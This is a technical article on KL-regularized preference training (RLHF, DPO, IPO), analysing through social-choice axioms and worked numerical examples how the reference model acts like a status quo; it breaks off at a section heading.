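# The reference model as a status quo in KL-regularized preference optimization

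## How KL-regularized preference training produces a policy

KL-regularized preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on human judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses, a statistical procedure turns the comparisons into numerical scores, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to a penalty for moving far from a fixed starting model, called the reference model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler alternative with the same mathematical target.

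The people who compare responses often disagree, so training has to combine many opinions into one model. Social choice theory, the formal study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, has tools for judging such combinations. It usually starts from ballots alone, but KL-regularized training also uses a reference model, a distribution over responses that existed before anyone expressed a preference. The reference model looks much like a status quo, which holds unless there is enough reason to leave it. How far the similarity goes depends on how the training objective uses the preferences and the reference model.

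### From comparisons to a reward

A language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability to every possible response y. This distribution is the model's policy, written π(y | x), or π(y) when the prompt is fixed, as it is in most of what follows.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask annotators which is better, and use those judgments to fit a reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. In the last stage, they train the policy to earn high reward. The SFT model normally serves as the reference model, π_ref, in this stage, though Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*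 that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also be used.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how comparisons come about. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a win rate of about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The win rate depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

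Annotators may disagree because they value different things, but this view treats disagreement as noise around one true scale of quality. When their values do differ, fitting a single number to each response combines their preferences by an old voting rule, the Borda count, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

The table illustrates the rule with a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with the candidates renamed K, L, M and N. A record of every voter's ranking, like this one, is called a profile.

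| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | K, L, M, N |
| 5 | K, M, L, N |
| 7 | L, N, M, K |
| 6 | M, L, N, K |

With four candidates, the Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last. L scores 44, M 38, K 24 and N 20. Dividing a candidate's score by 63 (21 voters times three rivals) gives the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers that candidate to a randomly drawn rival, which is about 70% for L and about 32% for N. The Borda score carries over to language models in this form, where the "rival" is a response drawn at random from those used for comparison.

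Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards follow the same order. Suppose the developers know the true frequency P(y ≻ z) for every pair, draw both members of each pair independently from a distribution D, and let each response take any reward whatever. The loss to minimize is the average of −P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)). Its derivative with respect to r(y) is

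D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where E_z averages over comparison responses z drawn from D. At a minimum the derivative is zero for every response, and therefore

E_z[P(y ≻ z)] = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the Borda score of y, and the right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. Because f is strictly increasing and the same for all responses, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo's work on paired comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the result for comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

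The Borda order can differ from the majority order. In the 21-voter profile, 11 voters prefer M to L, and M beats every rival head to head, yet L has the higher Borda score and would get the higher reward. Borda favours broad acceptability over narrow majorities. Halpern and colleagues point out, however, that many developers collapse each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which would put M first.

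The proof also requires that rewards be free to take any value. Practical reward models compute r from features of the text, which limits the rankings they can express. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. If the reward is a multiple of that feature, only two of the six possible rankings are available. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can even rank b above a when every voter prefers a. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of fixed width with bounded parameters. Their intuition is that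 a restricted reward has something like a limited capacity, and that frequent comparisons, or comparisons between very different responses, use up most of it. These constructions do not show how often this happens in a reward model with billions of parameters, which is an empirical question. The unrestricted case is the right one for studying the reference model, because there the reward respects unanimity and any violation in the final policy must come from the later stage.

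### From a reward to a policy

For a given prompt, the last stage of RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is the penalty, and the penalty weight β > 0 sets its size. (Notation varies. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that in their formulas a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The KL divergence is

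KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the log of how much likelier each has become. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In this direction it grows large when the new policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model almost never produces. In training, developers estimate it from samples: they generate a response, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract β times the difference from the reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind, mainly as a guard against over-optimizing an imperfect reward model.

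The maximizer has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Since r(y) = β · log e^(r(y)/β), the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

The denominator inside the logarithm is the reference probability multiplied by an exponential in the reward. These products do not in general sum to one. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), and define

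π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

which is a proper probability distribution. Substituting Z · π*(y) for the denominator gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π*. So π* is the unique optimal policy, with value β log Z, and any other policy's value is lower by β times its divergence from π*.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by an exponential factor that reflects the annotators' preferences through the reward. As β grows, the exponential factor approaches one and π* approaches π_ref. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the response with the highest reward among those with nonzero probability under the reference model. According to Kim and colleagues, a policy trained without the penalty puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score,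 so with two responses, any preference share above 50% gives the favourite a probability of one. The penalty removes this winner-take-all behaviour but also makes the policy depend on the reference model's probabilities.

### Why direct preference optimization has the same optimum

DPO dispenses with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning, so one might expect the reference model to play a different part in it. It does not, at least at the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues start from the closed form for π* and solve it for the reward:

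r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

The term β log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so it cancels. What remains is an expression for the annotators' choice probabilities in terms of two policies:

P(y ≻ z) = σ(β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − β · log(π*(z) / π_ref(z))).

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same maximum-likelihood fit as before, with β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as an implicit reward.

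Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables does not exclude any choice probabilities or optimal policy that the ordinary reward fit could have produced. Two rewards that differ by a constant for each prompt imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy, and under mild assumptions each family of such rewards contains one that has the DPO form. Given the same preference probabilities and a sufficiently flexible model, the exact DPO solution is therefore π*. DPO thus also inherits the Borda ordering, including its strengths and weaknesses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point when it observes that an implicit reward does not provide a theory of whose preferences count.

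DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, both aim for π*, but a real training run may end at a different policy. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached higher reward at every level of KL divergence, although both methods had the same objective. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy on the way there.

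### Pareto and monotonicity, for rewards and for policies

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are general conditions a reasonable rule should meet. Two of the least controversial axioms are about unanimity and added support.

Under the Pareto principle, also called unanimity, if all voters rank one candidate above another, the second should not win (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the 21-voter profile, every voter ranks L above N, so N is Pareto-dominated, and a rule that elected it would be hard to defend.

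Monotonicity requires that extra support never hurt a candidate. Some voting rules in public use violate this, including plurality with a runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first places advance to a second round. The encyclopedia gives a 17-voter example in which two voters move the original winner from second place to first on their ballots. This eliminates the rival whom the original winner would have beaten in the runoff. A different rival advances instead and beats the original winner by nine votes to eight.

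These axioms were made for rules that output a winner or a ranking. Preference training outputs a reward and then a policy, so the axioms can be applied to either.

Much of the literature applies the axioms to the reward. Ge and colleagues rank responses by reward and require a response to rank above another if everyone prefers it, and Nasipuri and colleagues state each axiom as a condition on r. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward does well by this test. If every annotator ranks a above b, then a beats b and beats each third response at least as often as b does, so a has the higher Borda score and the higher reward. Raising a response in someone's ranking increases its Borda score and no other response's, so it cannot fall in the reward order.

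Kim and colleagues define both axioms on the policy instead. Their Pareto condition, absolute Pareto, requires the policy to give y at least as much probability as z when every annotator ranks y above z. It compares only the final probabilities, regardless of what they were under the reference model. Their monotonicity condition, profile monotonicity, requires that a response never lose probability when an annotator ranks it higher and the other responses keep their relative order.

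A response with a higher reward is not necessarily more likely to appear, because its probability under π* also depends on π_ref. Hollender and Kraiczy nevertheless introduce Pareto optimality by saying that a response better on every principle should receive a higher reward and "thus" be more likely to appear. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not induce a policy that has them.

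### Three responses

To see the effect that dependence can have, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and every annotator ranks A over B over C. A might be a clear, direct answer of a kind the SFT model seldom gives, B a serviceable answer in its usual style, and C an answer that misses the point. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty weight β is 1.

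The set-up has to specify the rewards because the Bradley–Terry fit would have no finite solution if all annotators agreed and recorded their preferences without error. Widening the gaps between rewards would always improve the likelihood. Ge and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, noting that the loss may have no minimum. An unrestricted fit would give rewards of 2, 1 and 0 if annotators shared the ranking but mislabelled neighbouring pairs about 27% of the time and A against C about 12% of the time.

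With β = 1, we multiply each reference probability by e raised to the reward, then divide each product by the sum of the products, Z ≈ 2.350.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.157 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 1.631 | 0.694 |
| C | 0.35 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.149 |

DPO leads to the same numbers. The implicit rewards, log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)), are about 1.145 for A, 0.145 for B and −0.855 for C. They are exactly one point apart, like the original rewards, and adding log Z ≈ 0.855 to each recovers 2, 1 and 0.

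No policy scores higher on the objective than the one the optimizer found. The table below gives the objective's value for this policy and three alternatives, one of which swaps the optimal probabilities of A and B so that A has the highest probability.

| Policy | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model unchanged | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Optimal policy | 1.008 | 0.154 | 0.855 |
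| Optimal policy with A and B exchanged | 1.545 | 1.487 | 0.058 |
| Always A | 2.000 | 2.996 | −0.996 |

The exchange raises the average reward by about half a point, but the penalty for the extra divergence is more than twice that gain, and the resulting policy scores well below the unchanged reference model. Always giving everyone's favorite answer scores lowest of the four.

The policy produces B more than four times as often as A, even though every annotator judged A better than B, A has the higher reward, and the policy exactly maximizes the objective.

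## Which Pareto and monotonicity guarantees the optimal policy gives

B stays more likely than A in the three-response example because the reference model favours B by 12 to 1, and A's one-point lead in reward is too small to overcome those odds when β = 1. A formula for the odds between any two responses shows how large a lead A would need. The same formula determines which versions of the Pareto principle and of monotonicity hold for the optimal policy.

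### The odds identity

In the formula π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, the term Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when we divide π*(a) by π*(b):

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The odds of a against b under the optimal policy are therefore the reference odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and the penalty weight. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive the same identity for a broader family of training objectives. They restrict it to responses with positive probability under the reference model, because the ratios are otherwise undefined. For A and B, the reference odds are 1/12 and the factor is e, so the product is about 0.227, which matches the ratio of 0.157 to 0.694 in the optimal policy.

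Under the Bradley–Terry model, e^(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that an annotator prefers a to b, so with β = 1 the policy's odds are the reference odds times the annotators' odds. A wins about 73% of comparisons with B, which is odds of e to 1. To become the likelier response, A would need odds above 12 to 1, or a win rate above 92%. For other values of β, the annotators' odds are raised to the power 1/β, so A would need a win rate of a little over 56% with β = 0.1 and more than 99% with β = 2.

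### Three versions of the Pareto principle

There is more than one way to extend the Pareto principle to rules that output probabilities. The strictest, ex post efficiency, comes from the study of social decision schemes, which turn voters' rankings into a lottery over the candidates. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) defines such a scheme as ex post efficient if it gives probability zero to every Pareto-dominated candidate.

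The optimal policy violates ex post efficiency whenever some response is Pareto-dominated and the reference model has full support (gives every response positive probability). An exponential is never zero, so with finite rewards and β > 0 every response keeps some probability. In the example, everyone prefers A to B and to C, yet B and C together have 84% of the probability.

A relaxed condition allows dominated candidates some probability, up to a fixed cap. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that a rule that gives voters no reason to misreport and has no element of random dictatorship (following one randomly drawn voter) cannot bring the cap below 1/m, where m is the number of candidates. Choosing a candidate uniformly at random already achieves 1/m. KL-regularized training does worse. It gives B 69% in the example,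 more than twice the uniform share. For any fixed rewards and β, if the reference model gives B a probability close enough to one, the trained model will also give B a probability close to one, so no cap below one holds for all reference models.

Ex post efficiency is probably too strict a requirement for a language model. An editor can improve almost any long answer by changing a word or two. If all annotators preferred the edited answer, ex post efficiency would require that the model never produce the original.

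Absolute Pareto asks for less. If everyone prefers a to b, then a should be at least as likely as b. By the odds identity, this happens exactly when

(r(a) − r(b)) / β ≥ log(π_ref(b) / π_ref(a)).

If the reference model already gives a at least as much probability as b, the right side is zero or negative, and any lead in reward is enough. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) states more generally that when the reference model orders the responses as the utility function does, the fine-tuned policy preserves that order. A uniform reference model also gives absolute Pareto, since it favours no response. But for any lead in reward and any penalty weight, some reference model favours b strongly enough to keep it ahead.

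Kim and colleagues nevertheless say that RLHF satisfies absolute Pareto, but they mean RLHF without the KL penalty. That version always gives the response with the highest Borda score. A Pareto-dominated response never has the highest score, so it gets probability zero, and the policy satisfies even ex post efficiency. Adding the penalty removes both guarantees.

Relative Pareto requires that if everyone prefers a to b, the odds of a against b are higher under the new policy than under the reference model. The exponential factor in the odds identity exceeds one exactly when r(a) > r(b), whatever the reference odds are. Relative Pareto therefore holds for every full-support reference model and every finite β, provided the reward respects unanimity. Unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy this condition, but some restricted reward models do not. In the example, the odds of A against B rise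 from about 0.083 to 0.227.

Halpern and colleagues give a more general statement. They divide each response's probability under the optimal policy by its probability under the reference model, and show that these density ratios have the same order as the Borda scores:

Borda(a) > Borda(b) exactly when π*(a) / π_ref(a) > π*(b) / π_ref(b).

Relative Pareto is the special case in which the annotators are unanimous. The general result also covers pairs on which they disagree, where training can go against the majority. In the 21-voter profile, L has a higher Borda score than M, so training would raise the odds of L against M even though 11 voters prefer M.

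Relative Pareto adds little to the axiom for rewards. Each density ratio is e^(r(y)/β) / Z, so the ratios always have the same order as the rewards, and the policy satisfies relative Pareto exactly when the reward satisfies the ordinary Pareto principle. Relative Pareto also sets no minimum size for the change. With β = 100, a one-point lead in reward raises the odds by only about 1%, and the condition still holds.

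The proviso about the reward needs care when the comparison data are sparse. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) describes a dataset in which a beats b 100 times, b beats c once and c beats a once. The comparisons of each pair are unanimous, but the three results form a cycle, so no rewards can agree with all of them. The Bradley–Terry fit puts a above c and c above b, overriding both single comparisons. The paper therefore defines Pareto efficiency more narrowly. Its condition applies only when a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third response. Full rankings that all place a above b can fail to meet this condition, because a and b may do equally well against a third response. Such rankings still give a the higher Borda score, and therefore the higher reward, if every pair is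 compared equally often. This guarantee does not extend to data with only a few one-sided labels.

### How weak the penalty must be

When the reference model favours b, rearranging the condition for absolute Pareto gives a threshold for the penalty weight. The preferred response a becomes likelier than b when

β < (r(a) − r(b)) / log(π_ref(b) / π_ref(a)).

A's reward is 1 higher than B's, but B's reference probability is 12 times A's, so A overtakes B when β < 1 / ln 12 ≈ 0.40. At β = 0.4, just under the threshold, the three products of reference probability and exponentiated reward are 7.42, 7.31 and 0.35. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.492 and B about 0.485.

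| Penalty weight β | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No movement allowed (β → ∞) | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.671 | 0.237 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.694 | 0.149 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.590 | 0.047 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.023 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.0003 | 2.54 |

With finitely many responses and no ties in reward, developers can find a β small enough to put every pair in the order of the rewards, but lowering β moves the policy further from the reference model. In the example, the divergence at β = 0.4 is about six times the divergence at β = 1. The pair with the smallest reward gap relative to its log reference ratio determines how small β has to be. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and many are nearly equal in quality. A β that satisfied absolute Pareto for all of them could be so small that the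 penalty no longer protected against errors in the reward model.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters here, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. In a Bradley–Terry fit, more consistent labels produce larger reward gaps, which make it easier for A to overtake B at a given β.

### Two meanings of monotonicity

Monotonicity can mean either of two properties of a trained policy. Profile monotonicity means that a response does not lose probability when an annotator ranks it higher. The other property is that, for a fixed set of preferences, better-liked responses are more probable. The optimal policy has profile monotonicity, but it has the other property only when probabilities are measured relative to the reference model.

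The proof of profile monotonicity has to show that moving a response up in someone's ranking raises its reward relative to that of every other response. The Borda order alone is not enough, because the policy also depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. Moving a response up cannot lower its place in the reward order, but the response could in principle keep its place while its lead over others shrank.

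Suppose one annotator moves a up and leaves the other responses in the same relative order. The Borda score of a rises and no other score does. Suppose also that some response y other than a had the largest increase in fitted reward, or tied for it. Then r(y) − r(z) would be at least as large as before for every other response z, so the average E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] could not have fallen. At the Bradley–Terry optimum this average equals y's Borda score, which has not risen, so the average must be unchanged and every reward must have changed by the same amount. But then the corresponding average for a would also be unchanged, which contradicts the rise in its Borda score. Therefore a's reward rises relative to every other response's.

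The rest follows from writing the optimal policy in terms of those gaps:

π*(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{y≠a} [π_ref(y) / π_ref(a)] · exp((r(y) − r(a)) / β)).

Every term in the sum shrinks when a's reward rises relative to y's, so π*(a) rises. The argument assumes that the reward is unrestricted, that the fitted rewards are finite before and after the change, and that the distribution of comparisons, the reference model and β stay fixed. Noothigattu and colleagues prove the step about rewards under broader conditions. They show that adding a comparison that a wins against b never reduces a's lead over any alternative. Their theorem allows some pairs to have more comparisons than others, and it covers a large class of noise models besides Bradley–Terry.

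The guarantee covers only the response that the annotator moves. An annotator who promotes one response may also change which of two others ranks higher. In one simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues, with four alternatives and the related Thurstone–Mosteller noise model, adding wins for b over c also swapped the other two alternatives in the fitted order.

The direction of the change is certain, but its size depends on the reference model. Votes for a response that the reference model rarely produces raise its probability by much less. Suppose β = 1 and new votes raise A's reward from 2 to 2.5, while B's and C's rewards stay the same. In the running example, A's probability rises from 0.157 to 0.235, a gain of almost eight percentage points. If A's reference probability had been 0.001 instead of 0.05, with B and C keeping their relative proportions, the same votes would have raised A's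 probability from about 0.0035 to 0.0058.

The second kind of monotonicity extends absolute Pareto to pairs on which annotators disagree, and it fails for the same reason. A higher reward always means a higher density ratio, but the policy's probabilities follow the rewards only if the reference model or the penalty weight is favourable.

### When a response gains probability

A high density ratio is not the same as a gain, either. Training raises the probability of y above its reference value only if its density ratio exceeds one. The ratio is e^(r(y)/β) / Z, so the condition is

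r(y) > β log Z.

It might seem that a response should gain whenever its reward is above the reference model's average. The bar is higher than that. Since Z is the average of e^(r(y)/β) under the reference model, and the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

β log Z ≥ E_ref[r(y)],

where E_ref is the average over responses drawn from the reference model. Equality requires that all responses have the same reward.

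B has a reward of 1, and the average reward under the reference model is 0.70. At β = 1 the bar is about 0.855, and B's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.694. At β = 0.4 the bar is about 1.085, and B's probability falls from 0.600 to 0.485 although its reward is well above average. Every annotator prefers B to C, and the odds of B against C rise at both values of β.

The threshold β log Z changes with β because the probabilities must sum to 1. With a very strong penalty, it is close to the average reward under the reference model, and every response with above-average reward gains a little probability. As the penalty weakens, the threshold approaches the highest available reward, until only the best response gains. B's probability therefore rises at first and then falls. It peaks at β ≈ 1.03, where the policy's average reward reaches 1, the same as B's reward. As the penalty weakens further,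 the policy's average reward exceeds B's.

### Responses the reference model never produces

These guarantees assume that the reference model gives each response some probability. If π_ref(y) = 0, the formula gives π*(y) = 0 however high the reward, even if annotators unanimously support y. This is because any policy that gave y positive probability would have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, which no finite reward can offset. Profile monotonicity then holds only trivially for y, since its probability stays at zero when annotators rank y higher. Relative Pareto gives no useful guarantee for a response whose odds start at zero.

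Language models usually compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so strict exclusion is mostly an idealization. But very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If the reference model favors one response over another by 10^20 to 1, the second needs a reward more than 46β higher to become the more probable of the two under the optimal policy. At β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model then implies that annotators would prefer the first response only about once in 10^20 comparisons, which no dataset could establish. Reinforcement learning also learns from responses the policy generates, and a policy that starts at the reference model will almost never generate the second response.

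Missing comparisons cause a different problem for methods that learn directly from labelled pairs. Azar and colleagues consider three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, when annotators compare only two of them. The labels determine the odds between those two, but the training loss is the same whatever probability the policy gives the third. DPO has the same problem, because its loss also contains only the ratios between compared responses. Azar and colleagues prove that their own loss has a unique optimum if the comparisons cover exactly the responses that the reference model can produce. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty still applies to the third response, and the reward model has to score it by generalizing from the others.

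### When every label agrees

The analysis so far has also assumed finite rewards, but Azar and colleagues identify a case where this assumption fails. Suppose there are two responses, a and b, and everyone always chooses a, with no labelling errors. The Bradley–Terry fit then has no finite solution, and the reward gap grows without limit. In the odds identity, an infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite, so b ends up with probability zero. The penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference model, however large β is.

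Absolute Pareto and ex post efficiency both hold in this limit, but the mechanism behind them does not distinguish unanimity among all annotators from unanimity in a small sample. If 80% of annotators prefer a, five independent labels will all favour a about a third of the time. An exact DPO solution fitted to those five labels would eliminate a response that a fifth of annotators prefer. Azar and colleagues argue that such cases are common when there are many possible responses and few comparisons, because many responses will never win a comparison.

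In a small experiment on three responses, policies trained with DPO converged to always giving the top response, whatever penalty weight was tested. The data contained one comparison for each pair, with labels that formed a consistent ranking, and training ran for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. Standard RLHF is probably less exposed to this collapse in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can limit the collapse.

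The exception is narrower than it may appear, because a unanimous preference on one pair does not by itself make the reward gap infinite. Noothigattu and colleagues show that a finite fit exists when, within each connected group of responses, a chain of recorded wins leads from any response to any other. Suppose half of the annotators rank A over B over C, the other half rank C over A over B, and no one makes a labelling error. Everyone prefers A to B, but some annotators prefer B to C and others prefer C to A, so a chain of wins leads from B through C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted rewards are about 0.76 for A, 0 for C and −0.76 for B.

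The lead of A over B is then about 1.51. With β = 1, this multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4.5, so if the reference model favours B by 12 to 1, the optimal policy still produces B more than two and a half times as often as A. Absolute Pareto can thus fail even when the labels on the pair are unanimous and free of error, because disagreement about a third response is enough to keep the lead finite.

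### A method with a bounded effect

Azar and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the KL penalty effective when labels agree. They start from a general objective that rewards each response y with the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) over comparison responses z, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and subtracts a KL penalty with weight τ. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds function, log(q / (1 − q)), the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds function has no upper limit and rises steeply as q approaches 1. Moving a win rate from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds about as much as moving it from 50% to 67%.

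Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q instead. The reward of a response is then its average win rate, which is the Borda score itself, and the odds identity becomes

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((Borda(a) − Borda(b)) / τ).

Borda scores lie between zero and one, so the exponential factor is at most exp(1/τ), which is e² ≈ 7.4 at τ = 0.5. If the reference model favours b by 12 to 1, b therefore stays more likely under the optimal policy, even if every annotator prefers the alternative.

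The actual shift is usually smaller than the ceiling. With two responses and a comparison distribution that draws each half the time, a unanimous favourite has a Borda score of 3/4 and its rival has 1/4, because a response wins half of its comparisons with itself. The gap of 1/2 multiplies the favourite's reference odds by exp(1/(2τ)), or about 2.7 at τ = 0.5. Training on individual labels has the same target. For each labelled pair, IPO penalizes the policy if the log-odds of the winner against the loser rise by more or less than 1/(2τ) from their reference value, whereas the DPO loss keeps decreasing as the log-odds rise.

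In the three-response example, suppose annotators unanimously rank A over B over C, make no errors and compare responses drawn uniformly. The Borda scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. With τ = 0.5, IPO raises A's probability from 0.05 to about 0.11 and B's from 0.60 to about 0.68, and lowers C's from 0.35 to about 0.20. A would become more likely than B only if τ were below about 0.13. An exact DPO fit to the same unanimous labels would give A probability one at any penalty weight.

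IPO retains relative Pareto, since a unanimously preferred response has the higher Borda score. It also retains profile monotonicity, because moving a response up raises only its own Borda score. This proof is shorter than the one for Bradley–Terry rewards. Absolute Pareto fails for any pair on which the reference model's odds against the preferred response exceed exp(1/τ). Azar and colleagues designed the method to have this kind of limit, because they consider it safer for the policy to stay close to the reference model where data are scarce.

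## What a status quo is in choice theory, and which meanings fit the reference model

A method that keeps the policy near the reference model where data are scarce uses that model as a fallback, which is roughly what people mean by a status quo. But no author in the alignment literature seems to have called it that. Halpern and colleagues call it a fixed reference policy, as does *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, which studies how the penalty affects social choice axioms. The nearest wording is in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which mentions cases where the solution must stay "close to a known safe policy". The comparison to a status quo is an interpretation, and how well it works depends on which of four meanings of the term is meant.

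### An option that stays unless something beats it

In everyday decisions, the status quo is a single option, either doing nothing or keeping an earlier choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested its effect by giving 486 students questionnaires in two versions. In the neutral version of one question, the student has inherited money and must choose among four investments. In the other version, much of the inheritance is already in one of them. Students chose an option more often when it was already in place, although the effect weakened as their preferences grew stronger. Extrapolating to elections, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an incumbent would win 59% to 41% against a challenger who would otherwise have tied. Against three equally popular challengers, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%.

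Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) generalizes the standard theory of rational choice to allow for this bias. A later version, *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), describes a decision by a pair (S, x), where S is the set of options and x is the status quo. The status quo determines which options in S are appealing. The person chooses the appealing option with the highest utility, and keeps x if no other option is appealing. Under one axiom, making an option the status quo never hurts it in a choice between two options. Under another, a bad enough status quo has no influence. For example, someone who must choose between two job offers, and would become homeless by declining both, compares the offers as if there were no default.

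The reference model is a distribution over responses, so it cannot be x if S is a set of responses. It could be x if S is the set of all policies. But then it should sometimes remain the choice even when a small improvement is available, and under the KL penalty it never does. Unless every response that the reference model can produce has the same reward, the optimal policy differs from the reference model at every finite β. Moving a small amount of probability ε from a worse response to a better one increases the expected reward in proportion to ε but the divergence only on the order of ε², so a small enough move always increases the objective.

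Penalizing total variation distance instead of KL divergence would produce real inertia. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the objective subtracted c times the distance, moving probability ε from one response to another would add a penalty of cε, so the move would raise the objective only if the second response's reward were higher by more than c. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a value of c above 2 would leave the reference model unchanged. With c = 1.5, all of C's probability would move to A and B's would stay the same, giving 0.40, 0.60 and 0.

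The comparison works better for a system that always returns its most probable response, which is the one with the highest value of r(y) + β log π_ref(y). Suppose the reference model favours x and gives all other responses equal probability. Then the system returns x unless the reward of some other response y exceeds x's by more than β log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)). If any do, the system returns the one with the highest reward. This is Masatlioglu and Ok's rule, with "appealing" defined as a large enough lead in reward.

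Actual reference models also favour some of the remaining responses over others, so even a bad status quo affects the choice among them. A reference model that produced C 87% of the time, B 12% and A 1% would be poor by the annotators' standards, but it would still make B more than four times as likely as A after training with β = 1. In the experiments, the incumbent's advantage over each challenger, expressed as odds, also rises from about 1.4 with one challenger to about 1.9 with three. The optimal policy does not reproduce this, because its odds between two responses depend only on their own rewards and reference probabilities.

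### A default distribution that is costly to leave

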